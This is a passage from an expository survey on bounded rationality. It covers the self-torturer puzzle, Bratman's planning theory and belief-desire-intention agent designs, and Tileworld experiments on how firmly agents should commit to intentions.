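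Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast writing a book with buying milk on the way home past seven shops that sell it. No one shop is essential at the start, but someone who has walked past six has to stop at the seventh. With a book, it is vague how good it must be and how long it may take, so there is no session at which skipping work turns success into failure.

The best-known puzzle of this kind is from Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A person permanently wears a device that passes electric current through her body. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Each week she may turn it up one setting for $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, though the high settings are agony. At each setting, it seems worth turning the dial once more, but at 1,000 she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Her preferences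 are circular, so no utility function represents them, and orthodox theory says she is irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that most people would have much the same preferences.

According to White (2017), the most common solution is for her to adopt a reasonable plan about when to stop and keep to it. If this is right, an agent could need an intention no matter how well it calculates. Bratman defends such a solution. Suppose she plans to stop at setting 25 but is tempted to go on when she gets there. Bratman thinks she should keep to the plan because she can reasonably expect that, if she went on, she would slide all the way to the end and regret it.

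Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has no reason to expect the slide. She knows the last setting is unacceptable, so she can expect to stop before it. If she goes on to setting 26 and stops there, she has more money and feels no different, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. White also finds the plan-based approach incomplete, and thinks the same of Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach.

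### Tenenbaum's theory of extended ends

Decision theory starts from preferences, which an agent has at a given moment, and ends with a choice. In the theory Tenenbaum has since developed, reasoning starts and ends with actions that take time, as in "I am baking a cake, so I am making the batter." The basic attitude is the pursuit of an end, and the main principle is that someone pursuing an end must pursue sufficient means to it.

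*Rational Powers in Action III* describes a baker who stops to listen to the radio. At every moment she would rather listen for another millisecond, which will make no difference to the cake, but if she always does what she prefers, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that her end of baking a cake permits her to go back to work even when she most prefers to listen. It also requires her to use this permission often enough, but not at any particular moment. So someone can act rationally at every moment of an afternoon and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole. Tenenbaum therefore thinks that no set of preferences between momentary options can replace the pursuit of an end.

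Preferences still have a place in the theory, but they often come from ends. Someone building a house prefers brick to straw because brick makes a better house.

On this view, the self-torturer is pursuing two ends, a fairly painless life and enough money. She may stop turning the dial to limit her pain, but not before she has enough money. She is rational if she achieves both ends to an acceptable degree, and she doesn't need a plan or a special stopping point.

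If Tenenbaum is right, taking up an end changes what a person may rationally do. He imagines someone who lives only for singing and then discovers marathon running. On her first training run she finds that she can't do both as well as possible, because she sings badly when she is out of breath. She must now revise at least one of her ends, and neither the theory nor the strength of her desires determines which.

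### The decision theorist's answer

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, starts with versions of the puzzles that have exact numbers. John, a shepherd, can gain 200 units of utility by building a cairn before nightfall, ten hours away. The cairn needs exactly 15 stones. Moving each one takes half an hour, during which he misses a television programme worth 4 units. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then build without a break, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140 units. Waiting is better at every half-hour before that point but not once he reaches it, so he will build the cairn if he maximises utility at each step.

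The same approach works for the self-torturer. In Elson's example, the money is worth 5 per setting, and the disutility of the pain is roughly 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. The tenth turn of the dial adds 5 in money and a little over 4 in pain, so it is worth making. The eleventh adds 5 in money and nearly 6 in pain, so she should stop at setting 10. Other numbers would give another stopping point, but if all the turns together leave her worse off, at least one of them must have made her worse off, so the premise that every turn is worthwhile must be false.

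Nobody knows her own utilities this exactly. Elson compares the real puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but applying this principle repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that five grains are a heap. Most philosophers accept that the principle fails somewhere, although it is vague where. Similarly, some turn of the dial is the first that isn't worth making, but it is vague which. Within a borderline region, no setting is clearly better than the others, and stopping anywhere outside that region is clearly a mistake. The self-torturer should pick a setting in the region, just as the ass should pick a bundle.

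She doesn't have to keep to her pick, either. If she picks again at each setting and keeps going, she will reach one where another turn is clearly not worth making, and will stop about there. (Just where "clearly" begins is vague too.)

The same reasoning applies to the writer's project. Suppose her finished book would be worth 600, and she values an hour of reading the newspaper 0.5 more than an hour of writing. She doesn't know how long the book will take, but any total from 900 to 1,100 hours is equally likely. On average she will spend 1,000 hours and give up 500, so the book is worth writing. If she has 2,000 free hours and doesn't mind which ones she uses, she can take any particular Sunday off. But once she has only 1,100 hours left and has written nothing, skipping another hour would create a 1 in 200 chance of not finishing. She would gain 0.5 for an expected loss of 3, which puts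 her in the same position as the agent at the seventh shop.

How well these answers work depends mainly on how one judges isolated offers. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where a self-torturer should stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept. But under orthodox theory, belonging to a series doesn't by itself change whether a choice is rational, so if the self-torturer must refuse the next setting, Barry must refuse the injection.

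Part of the answer is that the self-torturer is already rich. *Rational Powers in Action III* therefore specifies that the two have the same wealth. If Barry's pain and wealth put him in Elson's borderline region, he wouldn't clearly be wrong to accept. Beyond that region, orthodox theory implies that he should turn down $100,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel. That is hard to believe, and Elson concedes that it is hard to see how refusing the money could be justified if the difference really is imperceptible.

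Frank Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject Quinn's argument. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, Arntzenius and McCarthy suggest that the self-torturer try the settings in various orders and describe each one. If she called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time, that would be evidence that the next one hurts slightly more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, and that a difference in how she describes the settings at other times need not be a difference in what she feels.

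Tenenbaum and Raffman also give an example that doesn't involve small differences in feeling. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and is as enjoyable as the last. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 and cancer has a disutility of 1,000,000, each cigarette has an expected disutility of 10. According to orthodox theory, someone who gets 15 units of pleasure from a cigarette should always smoke, and someone who gets 4 should never start. Tenenbaum and Raffman find it absurd that nobody could rationally smoke a few and then quit. Orthodox theory can allow this if the pleasure wears off, as it may well for many people. If the pleasure never changes, the theory implies that quitting after a few is a mistake. Comparing the case to a heap of sand doesn't help, because nothing in the smoking example is vague.

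In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that turning the dial always better satisfies the self-torturer's preferences, but denies that she always ought to turn it.

The disagreement is partly about what ends people have. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) says it is strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of sufficiency, and that people's interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague. If a writer simply wants a better book sooner, her utilities can reflect how good it is and how long it takes. Tenenbaum thinks that ends are indeterminate, and that a theory about pursuing ends efficiently should not prescribe which ends to have. He argues that decision theory does prescribe ends, because it requires complete preferences.

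This is an objection to using ideal agents as a standard for people. It doesn't show that an agent with complete, consistent preferences would have to commit, since the self-torturer's preferences are circular. But if Tenenbaum is right, some people take up ends in a substantial sense because their ends are indeterminate, and thinking faster would not change that.

Even so, Tenenbaum's theory doesn't give a perfectly rational agent any need for plans. If such an agent were writing a book, it would do enough work in time without deciding in advance when to do it. He thinks the theory doesn't need intentions about the future as a separate part, and that people rely on intermediate policies because they are bad at managing long projects. A novelist might resolve to write 2,000 words a week, or never to leave home on Wednesdays between nine and seven. The stricter policy makes it easier for her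 to finish the novel, but she has to give up anything that would take her out during those hours.

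## How do planning costs turn some valued outcomes into goals an agent acts on?

Savage's axioms allow an ideal agent to settle its whole life in one choice, but Savage did not think anybody could live that way. He illustrated the difficulty with two proverbs, "Look before you leap", meaning choose a complete strategy now, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", meaning leave each matter until it arises. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called the first proverb "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" if carried to its limit. Savage thought people could not plan even a picnic that way.

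Savage still built his theory on the first proverb, "Look before you leap", but confined it to what he called small worlds. A small world leaves out so much detail that a person can work out the consequences of every act before choosing. The umbrella problem, with two acts and two kinds of weather, is an example. Savage could give no rule for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore adds that in a larger world, a person would be foolish not to think again when something happens whose implications she had not explored. So expected-utility theory ranks the options a person has already identified, and Savage had no theory of how she identifies them.

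In *Against Optimality*, Pollock illustrates the size of the full table with an agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings. Such an agent could find itself in 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. By one estimate, the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. Pollock thinks it preposterous to suppose that general instructions, which can each cover many situations, would make a complete policy feasible for a real agent.

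People do manage some problems of this size. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the player earns $100 if it succeeds. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a block that isn't greasy, but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The player has 300 turns and may pay $1 between turns to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. A first press gains 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53 on average, and a second press on the same button gains at most $8. A complete policy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge. People avoid working one out because they think only about the situations their own plan could lead to.

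### Plans that leave most things open

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people don't leave every decision until they have to act. Deliberation takes time, and they may have little of it by then. They also need to coordinate their activities with other people's and with their own later ones. So they settle some matters early and leave the rest for later, which puts them somewhere between Savage's two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it."

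The theory comes from Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as parts of partial plans. Such a plan can leave periods of time open, as when someone has arranged her morning and evening but not her afternoon. It can also leave out details of means, as when Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not decided how to reach the airport.

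This intention gives him a problem to solve, and his other plans rule out some of the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine to the airport because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Only this last step looks like the expected-utility calculation, and it compares two options instead of everything he could do that Sunday.

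Leaving means open also makes it easier to keep plans consistent. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book, but she can plan to buy the book, because she may use a card. If she has already planned to pay cash, she can change that detail and still intend to buy the book. She does eventually have to decide how to pay. Bratman calls this requirement means-end coherence, which means that at any time a plan needs as much detail as the agent believes it must have by then to succeed.

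Limited agents also need stable plans, because a plan they kept reconsidering would save them no thinking and nobody could rely on it.

In Bratman's theory, the basic reasons for an action come from the agent's desires and beliefs, and intending the action does not make it more worth doing. Intentions affect which decisions are rational by determining which options are relevant and admissible. It is rational to let them do this because a planning system helps the agent satisfy its desires overall. An agent that adopts the letter's arrival as a goal therefore still assigns it a value of 3, as the definition of goal adoption requires.

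### A design for a planning agent

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into an outline for a robot or computer program. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately, so computer scientists call such a design a belief-desire-intention architecture. It also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions achieve which effects. Knowing a recipe for posting letters does not amount to having a plan to post one. Five components work on these stores:

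- The means-end reasoner takes a plan that the agent has already adopted and proposes ways to fill it in. It may do this early, but it must do it before the gap endangers the plan.
- The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes that the agent notices, including options that serve none of its existing plans. Some of them are ways of avoiding a new threat.
- The compatibility filter checks every proposed option against the agent's plans and passes on those that fit.
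- The filter override runs alongside it and holds a set of conditions under which an option deserves attention even though it doesn't fit. If an option meets one of them, the intention that stands in its way comes up for reconsideration too.
- The deliberation process weighs the remaining options against each other. It produces intentions, which the agent adds to its plans.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do, for which fast methods exist. They accept that a fast filter may be "leaky" and let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged" and block some that don't.

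Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, illustrates the override. She brings a new picture tube to fix a dead screen. If she finds that somebody has just turned the contrast down, the override should make her reconsider, because turning it up is far cheaper than replacing the tube. If she finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind nearby, she may do better to fit the one she brought without comparing them, even if the spare is slightly superior.

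Ideally, Rosie would reconsider only when doing so leads to a change that is worth the thinking. Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture can guarantee this. They add that a robot that managed it would not need to deliberate in such cases, because it would reconsider only when the new option was the right one and so could simply take it.

They offer the design as a remedy for limited computation. They grant that it may be plausible that an idealised agent without such limits computes at every instant which available course of action has the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time for this, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions behind its reasoning.

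### The letter's way through the design

The agent on the parcel round intends to deliver the parcel before an office closes, but has not settled its exact route. It also has the letter in its bag. It values the letter's arrival but has no plans for delivering it, so the means-end reasoner does not look for ways to do so.

At a crossing, the agent notices that the roadworks near the post box have gone. The opportunity analyser proposes a detour. A twenty-minute detour would still leave time to deliver the parcel, so the compatibility filter passes the option on. The agent now works out how far it would have to walk and how much the delay would matter, and finds that c, the utility lost by making the detour, is 1.5. Posting the letter is worth 2.4, so the agent expects a net gain of 0.9. The deliberation process produces an intention to post the letter, which the agent adds to its plans.

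The agent adopts the goal when it makes that addition. Just before, it learned that the roadworks had gone and that c was 1.5. An ideal agent could have set off because of those changes in belief alone. The limited agent's plans change too, and this affects how it thinks from then on. Its means-end reasoner starts looking for the best streets and a postbox with a collection today. Its compatibility filter tests new options against the plans for both the letter and the parcel. If a neighbour asks the agent to return a library book, which would take up the same twenty minutes, the filter rejects the request before the agent has weighed it.

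An agent can also drop a goal without valuing the outcome any less. If an agent plans to post a letter and finds the post box sealed, its plan lacks a means, so the means-end reasoner searches for another box. If no other box is within reach, the agent abandons the plan to post the letter. Posting it was not a means to some further plan, so no other plan is left incomplete. The agent still values having the letter posted, and the opportunity analyser may propose it again later.

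Some recent designs for AI agents also store commitments explicitly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a personal assistant that watches events on its user's behalf. Within a short time it might receive a warning from a system at work, messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. It compares these with its standing commitments, then decides whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but its framework separates taking up a commitment from starting to act on it. On the parcel round these happen together, because the agent sets off for the post box as soon as it takes up the letter, whereas an assistant might hold a commitment for months before it needs to act.

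### What a stored decision saves

Suppose that working out whether the detour is worthwhile lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, through lost time and effort. There are ten junctions on the way to the post box, counting the one where the agent first looks into the matter. It could assess the detour once and keep to the result, or assess it again at every junction:

One assessment: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

Ten assessments: 0.9 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.1

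Storing the decision saves a limited agent 2.7. If it had to reassess at every junction, it would do better never to think about the letter. An ideal agent loses nothing by reassessing, so it gains 0.9 whether or not it stores the decision.

The nine extra assessments might turn up something useful. Suppose that at each junction the agent has a 5% chance of finding a reason to turn back, and that turning back would then save 1. Each extra assessment is then worth 0.05 on average, far less than 0.3. Reassessing would be worthwhile only where surprises were more likely or more serious.

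The cost of thinking also helps determine which outcomes an agent looks into. Before its first assessment, the agent does not know c. Suppose c could be 1.5 or 3.5, and the agent will go straight on if it doesn't look. Looking gains 0.9 if c is 1.5 and nothing if c is 3.5, so it is worth its cost of 0.3 only if the chance of the lower figure is above a third. Below that, the agent should leave the letter in its bag without finding out whether the detour would have been worthwhile. For the same reason, it may value hundreds of outcomes and never plan for them.

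Adopting a goal has to be something other than a change of belief, so a sceptic could object that the agent has only stored the belief that the detour would gain it 0.9. We can test this by comparing two agents with the same belief. Both have looked and found that c is 1.5, but only one has added posting the letter to its plans. A friend then invites each of them for coffee, which would take the same twenty minutes. Working out how good the coffee would be and how it would affect the rest of the round again costs 0.3. The coffee would be worth 1.0, but neither agent knows this yet.

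The uncommitted agent considers the invitation and goes for coffee. It gains 1.0 from the coffee but loses 0.3 by comparing the options, so it ends up with 0.7. The committed agent's filter rejects the invitation, so it posts the letter and gains 0.9. The two agents had the same beliefs, utilities and surroundings when the friend appeared, and they acted differently because one had already committed to posting the letter. The difference therefore passes the test for goal adoption. An ideal agent would have gone for coffee whether or not it had committed earlier, and would have kept the whole 1.0.

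Bratman calls this a "would-change/not-worth-it" case. The committed agent would reasonably change its mind if it reconsidered, but it would gain 0.1 from the change and lose 0.3 by reconsidering. If the coffee had been worth 1.5, the uncommitted agent would have ended up with 1.2 and the committed agent with 0.9. A stored decision leaves the agent better off if such offers are rare enough, or if the override makes it reconsider when one comes up.

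The uncommitted agent could protect itself with a general rule, such as never weighing casual invitations when it already has a good use for the next twenty minutes. But to apply the rule, it would need a record that it was going to spend those minutes on the letter, and that record would effectively be an intention. This leaves open whether both agents are simply maximising utility once thinking costs are included in it.

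### Trimming the options before choosing

The committed agent never compared coffee with the letter, because its plans had removed coffee from the problem. Roy argues that an ideal agent's plans are just strategies, but he thinks limited agents need plans to rule out options in this way, because for them constructing a manageable problem is as important as solving it.

His example is a couple deciding how to spend an evening. They could go to a concert or a football match, work at home, see other friends or visit a mother. They could go to the concert by tram or by bicycle, in a red shirt or a blue one. A game theorist would give them only two options, the concert and the match. If they already intend to go to one or the other, that intention rules out an evening at home and makes the colour of the shirt irrelevant, which leaves the game theorist's two options.

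Roy uses the term "deliberative strategy" for any process that takes a set of options and returns a set of options. Such a process complies with a plan if it removes options that would prevent the agent from fulfilling the plan and groups together options that differ only in details finer than those the plan has to settle. A precise plan excludes many options, but a very general one, such as getting a doctorate, excludes few, so grouping accounts for most of the reduction in options. Roy conjectures that removing and grouping together usually leave few enough options for a limited agent to handle. His limited agents also have some gaps in their preferences, and they are more likely to be able to rank a short list completely. They then maximise expected utility in the ordinary way.

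To trim the full set of options, an agent apparently has to represent it first, which it can't do. Roy regards this as a serious objection and only sketches some replies. The trimming may be a reflex or unconscious, or the agent may start from a very small set and enlarge it. Starting from a small set fits the 1988 architecture well, since the filter there only receives options that another component has proposed.

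An agent can also trim its options badly. If it always kept exactly two, it would often discard a good one. Roy suggests that if two deliberative strategies produce equally complex problems, but the best option left by one is far better than the best left by the other, it is more rational to use the strategy that leaves the better option.

In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy formalises this trimming of options. An agent that intends to get one of a set of results discards every option whose chance of producing such a result is below a threshold p. If p is 0, the agent discards nothing and is an ordinary maximiser. If p is 1, it keeps only options that guarantee success. Suppose the agent intends that the letter arrives and p is 0.7. It discards the option of leaving the letter in the bag, which has no chance of success, and keeps ordinary post, which has a chance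 of 0.8. If p were 0.9, it would discard ordinary post too and have to use something more reliable, such as registered post.

Trimming options this way can lead the agent away from the best one, which van Hees and Roy's postulates ruled out for full plans. If c has risen to 2.5, going straight on is best, but an agent committed to the letter has already discarded that option. Intentions can therefore change what the agent chooses, including for the worse.

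Trimming may also discard lotteries that the continuity condition relies on, so the usual proof that the agent's choices maximise some utility function fails. The proof still works in special cases, for instance when every discarded option has an equally good counterpart among those that remain. Roy considers keeping all the options and ranking the unwanted ones last. He rejects this because the agent would still be choosing from the full set, which trimming was meant to shrink. It would also turn taking up the letter into a change of preferences, but adopting a goal doesn't change what the agent prefers.

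### Improving a master plan

Filtering protects the plans an agent already has, but the agent also needs a way to judge new ones. Pollock argues that the agent can't judge them by comparing the expected values of individual plans or actions.

Pollock begins with actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. Carrying both loads at once may have the highest expected value of any single trip, even though it risks damaging the springs. Two trips would be better if there is time, but each delivers only half the goods, so an agent that ranked trips one at a time would overload the truck. Pollock takes this as a refutation of classical decision theory. The objection doesn't apply to the ideal agent, because it evaluates the first trip together with the best way to continue, which after delivering the gold is to fetch the silver.

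The natural remedy is to rank whole plans, but this creates a problem for limited agents. Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. To put numbers on his example, let delivery to the first office be worth 5, delivery to the second 4, and recharging the battery 3. Delivering to the first office is then worth less than the competing plan of delivering to the second and recharging, which is worth 7. Delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 8, but a plan that includes some other useful errand is worth more still. If the robot could adopt a plan only when no competing plan had a higher expected value, it would never adopt any. Plans of different scope can't be ranked individually by expected value, because adding more to a worse plan can always raise its value above that of a better one. Only plans for the rest of the agent's existence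 avoid this problem, since nothing can be added to them, and no real agent can construct one.

So Pollock evaluates a new plan by what it adds to the plans the agent already has. He merges all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out into a single master plan, M. The value of making a change C to it is

MEV(C, M) = EV(M changed by C) − EV(M)

where EV stands for expected value and MEV for marginal expected value. It is rational for the agent to make the change if and only if this is positive. One change may delete several plans and add several others. The agent with the truck would delete the overloaded trip and add two ordinary ones.

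If the agent on the parcel round has no other plans, adding the detour raises utility by 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. But if it already plans to post the letter on its way home, when it will pass a post box anyway, the detour brings no further benefit and still lowers utility by 1.5. The gain from taking up a goal therefore depends on which goals the agent has already taken up.

Pollock calls this locally global planning, because the agent builds small plans and uses them to improve its master plan. The search for improvements never ends, so the agent has to act on the best master plan it has found so far and replace parts of it as it finds better ones. This is manageable if most plans don't interfere with each other, because the agent can then assume that the value of a new plan adds to the value of the old ones until it finds a reason to think otherwise. Pollock presents his ideas about implementation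 as speculative and did not build the planner. His formula has no term for the effort of finding and checking a change, so an agent using it would still have to decide when to stop looking.

On this view, two agents with the same information and utilities can pursue different goals because they thought of things in a different order. Suppose each has twenty minutes to spare. One thinks first of the letter, which would gain it 0.9, and the other of a library book, which would gain it 0.8. Each adds its errand to its master plan. The second agent would do better to swap, but it will keep walking to the library until it considers doing so.

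Pollock holds that any valuable state of affairs can be a goal, and that choosing it as one starts a search for ways to achieve it. On his view, agents need goals because they can't survey plans at random until they find a good one. An agent will have no way to construct a plan for many of the outcomes it values. It records these as desirable and does nothing about them unless it later comes across a way to achieve them. An agent therefore takes up a goal when it starts searching for a plan, whereas in the 1988 architecture it forms an intention when deliberation ends. It may take up a goal without forming an intention, if it looks for a way to post the letter and finds none worth the trouble.

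In Pollock's best-known kind of example, a robot exploring another planet sees a sandstorm coming and adopts the goal of finding shelter. Pollock denies that this is just one instance of a permanent goal of never being caught in a storm. A single failure would make that goal unachievable, but the robot should still try to avoid the next storm. He therefore treats the robot's general aversion to storms as a disposition to form goals. But an ideal robot with the same aversion would also head for shelter, because seeing the storm would change its beliefs. The limited robot differs in that it now concentrates on planning how to reach shelter and ignores most of the other things it could plan for.

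### Goals with conditions for dropping them

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque use formal logic to specify when an agent may drop a stored goal. They analyse an intention as a choice combined with a commitment to it. The simplest case is the persistent goal, which the agent drops only when it believes the goal has been achieved or cannot be achieved.

This commitment is very firm. Suppose the agent has taken up the goal of posting the letter and then learns, before setting out, that new roadworks have raised c from 1.5 to 2.5. The letter is still in the bag and the agent can still post it, so neither condition for dropping the goal holds. The agent sets out, although this leaves it 0.1 worse off than going straight on. In the 1988 architecture, the outcome would depend on whether the roadworks triggered the override.

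Cohen and Levesque also allow commitments that an agent may drop when it stops believing the reason for them. If the agent is posting the letter because a friend needs it by Friday, it can give up once it learns that the friend no longer does. It could also make its commitment depend on the belief that the detour is worth more than it costs. If that belief were always up to date, the agent would give up in the same cases as an ideal agent. But keeping the belief up to date means assessing the detour repeatedly, and each assessment costs 0.3.

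## How firmly should a limited agent hold a goal it has taken up?

An agent that reassessed the detour at every junction would act just like one that had never taken up the goal of posting the letter, except when its options were tied. Taking up a goal changes what an agent does only if the agent sometimes doesn't reconsider when it could. But an agent that never reconsidered would keep walking towards a post box it could see was sealed. The best policy is usually somewhere in between, depending on how much effort reconsidering takes and how often it helps.

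### A rule for reconsidering

Let k be the cost of reconsidering, p the probability that reconsidering would change the agent's decision, and g the average gain when it does. An agent that reconsiders always pays k. With probability 1 − p, it then does what it was going to do anyway and gains nothing. With probability p, it changes course and gains g on average. So:

Net gain from reconsidering = p × g − k

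The agent should reconsider when p × g is greater than k.

Suppose the agent is on its way to the post box, and a street market sometimes blocks the road ahead. On market days, the rest of the detour lowers the agent's utility by 4.4, which is 2 more than posting the letter adds, so turning back would gain the agent 2. Reconsidering, which includes finding out about the market, lowers its utility by 0.3. If the chance of a market is 5%, the expected gain from reconsidering is only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the agent should keep walking. If it then passes a van full of market stalls and the chance rises to 20%, the expected gain is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it should stop and reconsider. The break-even chance is 0.3 / 2 = 15%.

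Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, use a different standard. They call an agent optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so will change its intentions, however small the gain. When the friend offered coffee worth 1.0, for example, deliberating would have changed the committed agent's plans, but the agent would have lost 0.3 by deliberating and gained only 0.1 from the change.

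No design can guarantee this, as Bratman and colleagues said of Rosie, so Milou, the simulated robot that Parsons and colleagues describe, relies on signs instead. Milou has to fetch one potato crisp from room A and another from room B. Its navigation system continually rates how well the current plan suits the situation, from 0 to 1. When Milou finds the main door to A closed, the rating falls to 0, then settles at 0.2 once the system finds another route through a cluttered corridor. The low rating makes Milou reconsider, and it goes to B first. When it returns, the door is still closed, so the rating falls and Milou reconsiders again. It now has no other errand to do first, so it takes the corridor.

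Under the rule, the second reconsideration was wasted effort, because no alternative was left and so p was close to 0. A falling rating shows that a plan has got worse, but reconsidering helps only if something else might be better.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing how firmly an agent should commit. (Martha Pollack, who also worked on the 1988 planning architecture, is a different person from John Pollock, who proposed master plans.) A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear as it works, at a rate the experimenter sets.

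According to *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents* (Cariani, 2024), the more sophisticated version of the robot rated each hole by dividing the hole's points by the work involved, measured as the distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needed. A 6-point hole four steps away, with its only tile one step from it, would get 6 / (4 + 2) = 1. After choosing a hole, the robot reconsidered only if another hole was worth more points than the current one by more than a set margin. It rarely reconsidered when the margin was large, but a low enough negative margin made it weigh every option that came up.

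Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best policy would depend largely on the environment. Pollack later found the original Tileworld too simple for studying the value of extra deliberation. The robot's only kind of goal was to fill a hole, and it earned the same score however it did so.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, made the world simpler still. They left out the tiles, so that the agent scored just by reaching a hole, and let it see the whole grid at no cost. They compared three kinds of agent. A bold agent finished each plan before reconsidering, a cautious one reconsidered at every step, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. According to Cariani, the bold agent did best in slowly changing worlds, where it wasted no time on reconsidering, and the cautious one did best in very fast ones. (Cariani would prefer to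 call bold agents "stubborn", since changing one's plans can also be bold.)

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge give more detail on where the ranking reverses. They used a 20 × 20 grid and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. The world took between 1 and 80 steps for each step of the agent, and making a plan took the agent 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They measured an agent's effectiveness as the points it scored divided by the points it could in principle have scored.

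When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective in slow worlds, but the cautious agent became more effective once the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's. At that speed, a hole lasted for about 21 of the agent's steps on average, and a new one appeared about every five steps. Many of the bold agent's targets must have disappeared, or stopped being the closest, before it reached them. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most, because it made a new plan after every move and spent about four-fifths of its time planning.

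Surprisingly, the bold agent sometimes did better even when planning was free. If k is 0, the rule implies that the agent should reconsider whenever there is any chance of a gain. But the rule also assumes that a changed decision is better on average, and these agents used the crude method of always choosing the closest hole, even if a slightly more distant one had several others around it. A cautious agent may therefore sometimes have left a good target for a worse one, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

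In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack replicated the advantage of commitment in a richer Tileworld. The robot now had to refuel at a station, could stockpile tiles and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of a matching shape. The experiments covered 14 levels of commitment, from a robot that stopped to weigh every change it noticed to one that seldom reconsidered before completing its plan. Pollack ran 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each level at each of 11 rates of change, from 1 to 60.

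More committed robots tended to score higher, though beyond a certain point further commitment made no difference. The most committed robot outscored the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was modest and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Pollack compared the two with a t statistic, which measures a difference relative to the random variation between trials. It rose from 1.1 at a rate of 1 to 7.0 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.7 at a rate of 60.

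Pollack explains this pattern with two effects that grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, few new options appear and the robot has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. In a faster world, ignoring them saves more, but the robot also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more by missing a good option. In the rule, a faster world can raise both k and p × g, so the rate of change alone doesn't determine how firm an agent should be.

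Commitment was never a disadvantage in Pollack's experiment, but it became one in Schut and Wooldridge's. The two experiments used different worlds, so a rate of 28 may not mean the same thing in both. Pollack's committed robot could also respond to an option that looked important enough, whereas a fully bold agent could not.

### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

In these experiments, the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to choose its own level as it ran. They adapted a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberating as an action whose value is the estimated improvement in what the agent does next, minus the utility lost to the time deliberating takes. The agent has a default action, such as the next step of its plan, and deliberates only if the value of doing so is positive. The reconsideration rule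 is a simple case of this model, with p × g as the estimated improvement.

The full estimate would take too much computation, so Schut and Wooldridge used a shortcut. Their adaptive agent takes its average distance from every square on the grid and divides it by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If its target is closer than the result, it keeps going, and otherwise it deliberates. For example, if the average distance is 10 steps and an estimated two holes have appeared, the result is five steps. The agent would keep going if its target were three steps away, but deliberate if it were eight steps away.

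When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took four time steps, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

It also became less committed as planning took longer, although the rule implies that an agent should hold its goals more firmly when reconsidering takes more time. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more things change while the agent is planning, so it needs to replan sooner. This is a fair point, since longer planning can raise both p and k. But their shortcut has no term for the time lost to planning, so the agent could not have taken that loss into account. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents should be less firm when thinking takes longer.

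Cariani doubts that the shortcut is a good measure of the value of deliberating. It ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. It also makes an agent near the edge of the grid more committed than one in the middle, because the agent near the edge is farther, on average, from the other squares. Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons later developed a second version, which treats the choice of when to reconsider as a Markov decision process in which the agent can't observe everything. Cariani has similar doubts about that version.

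### Comparison with optimal policies

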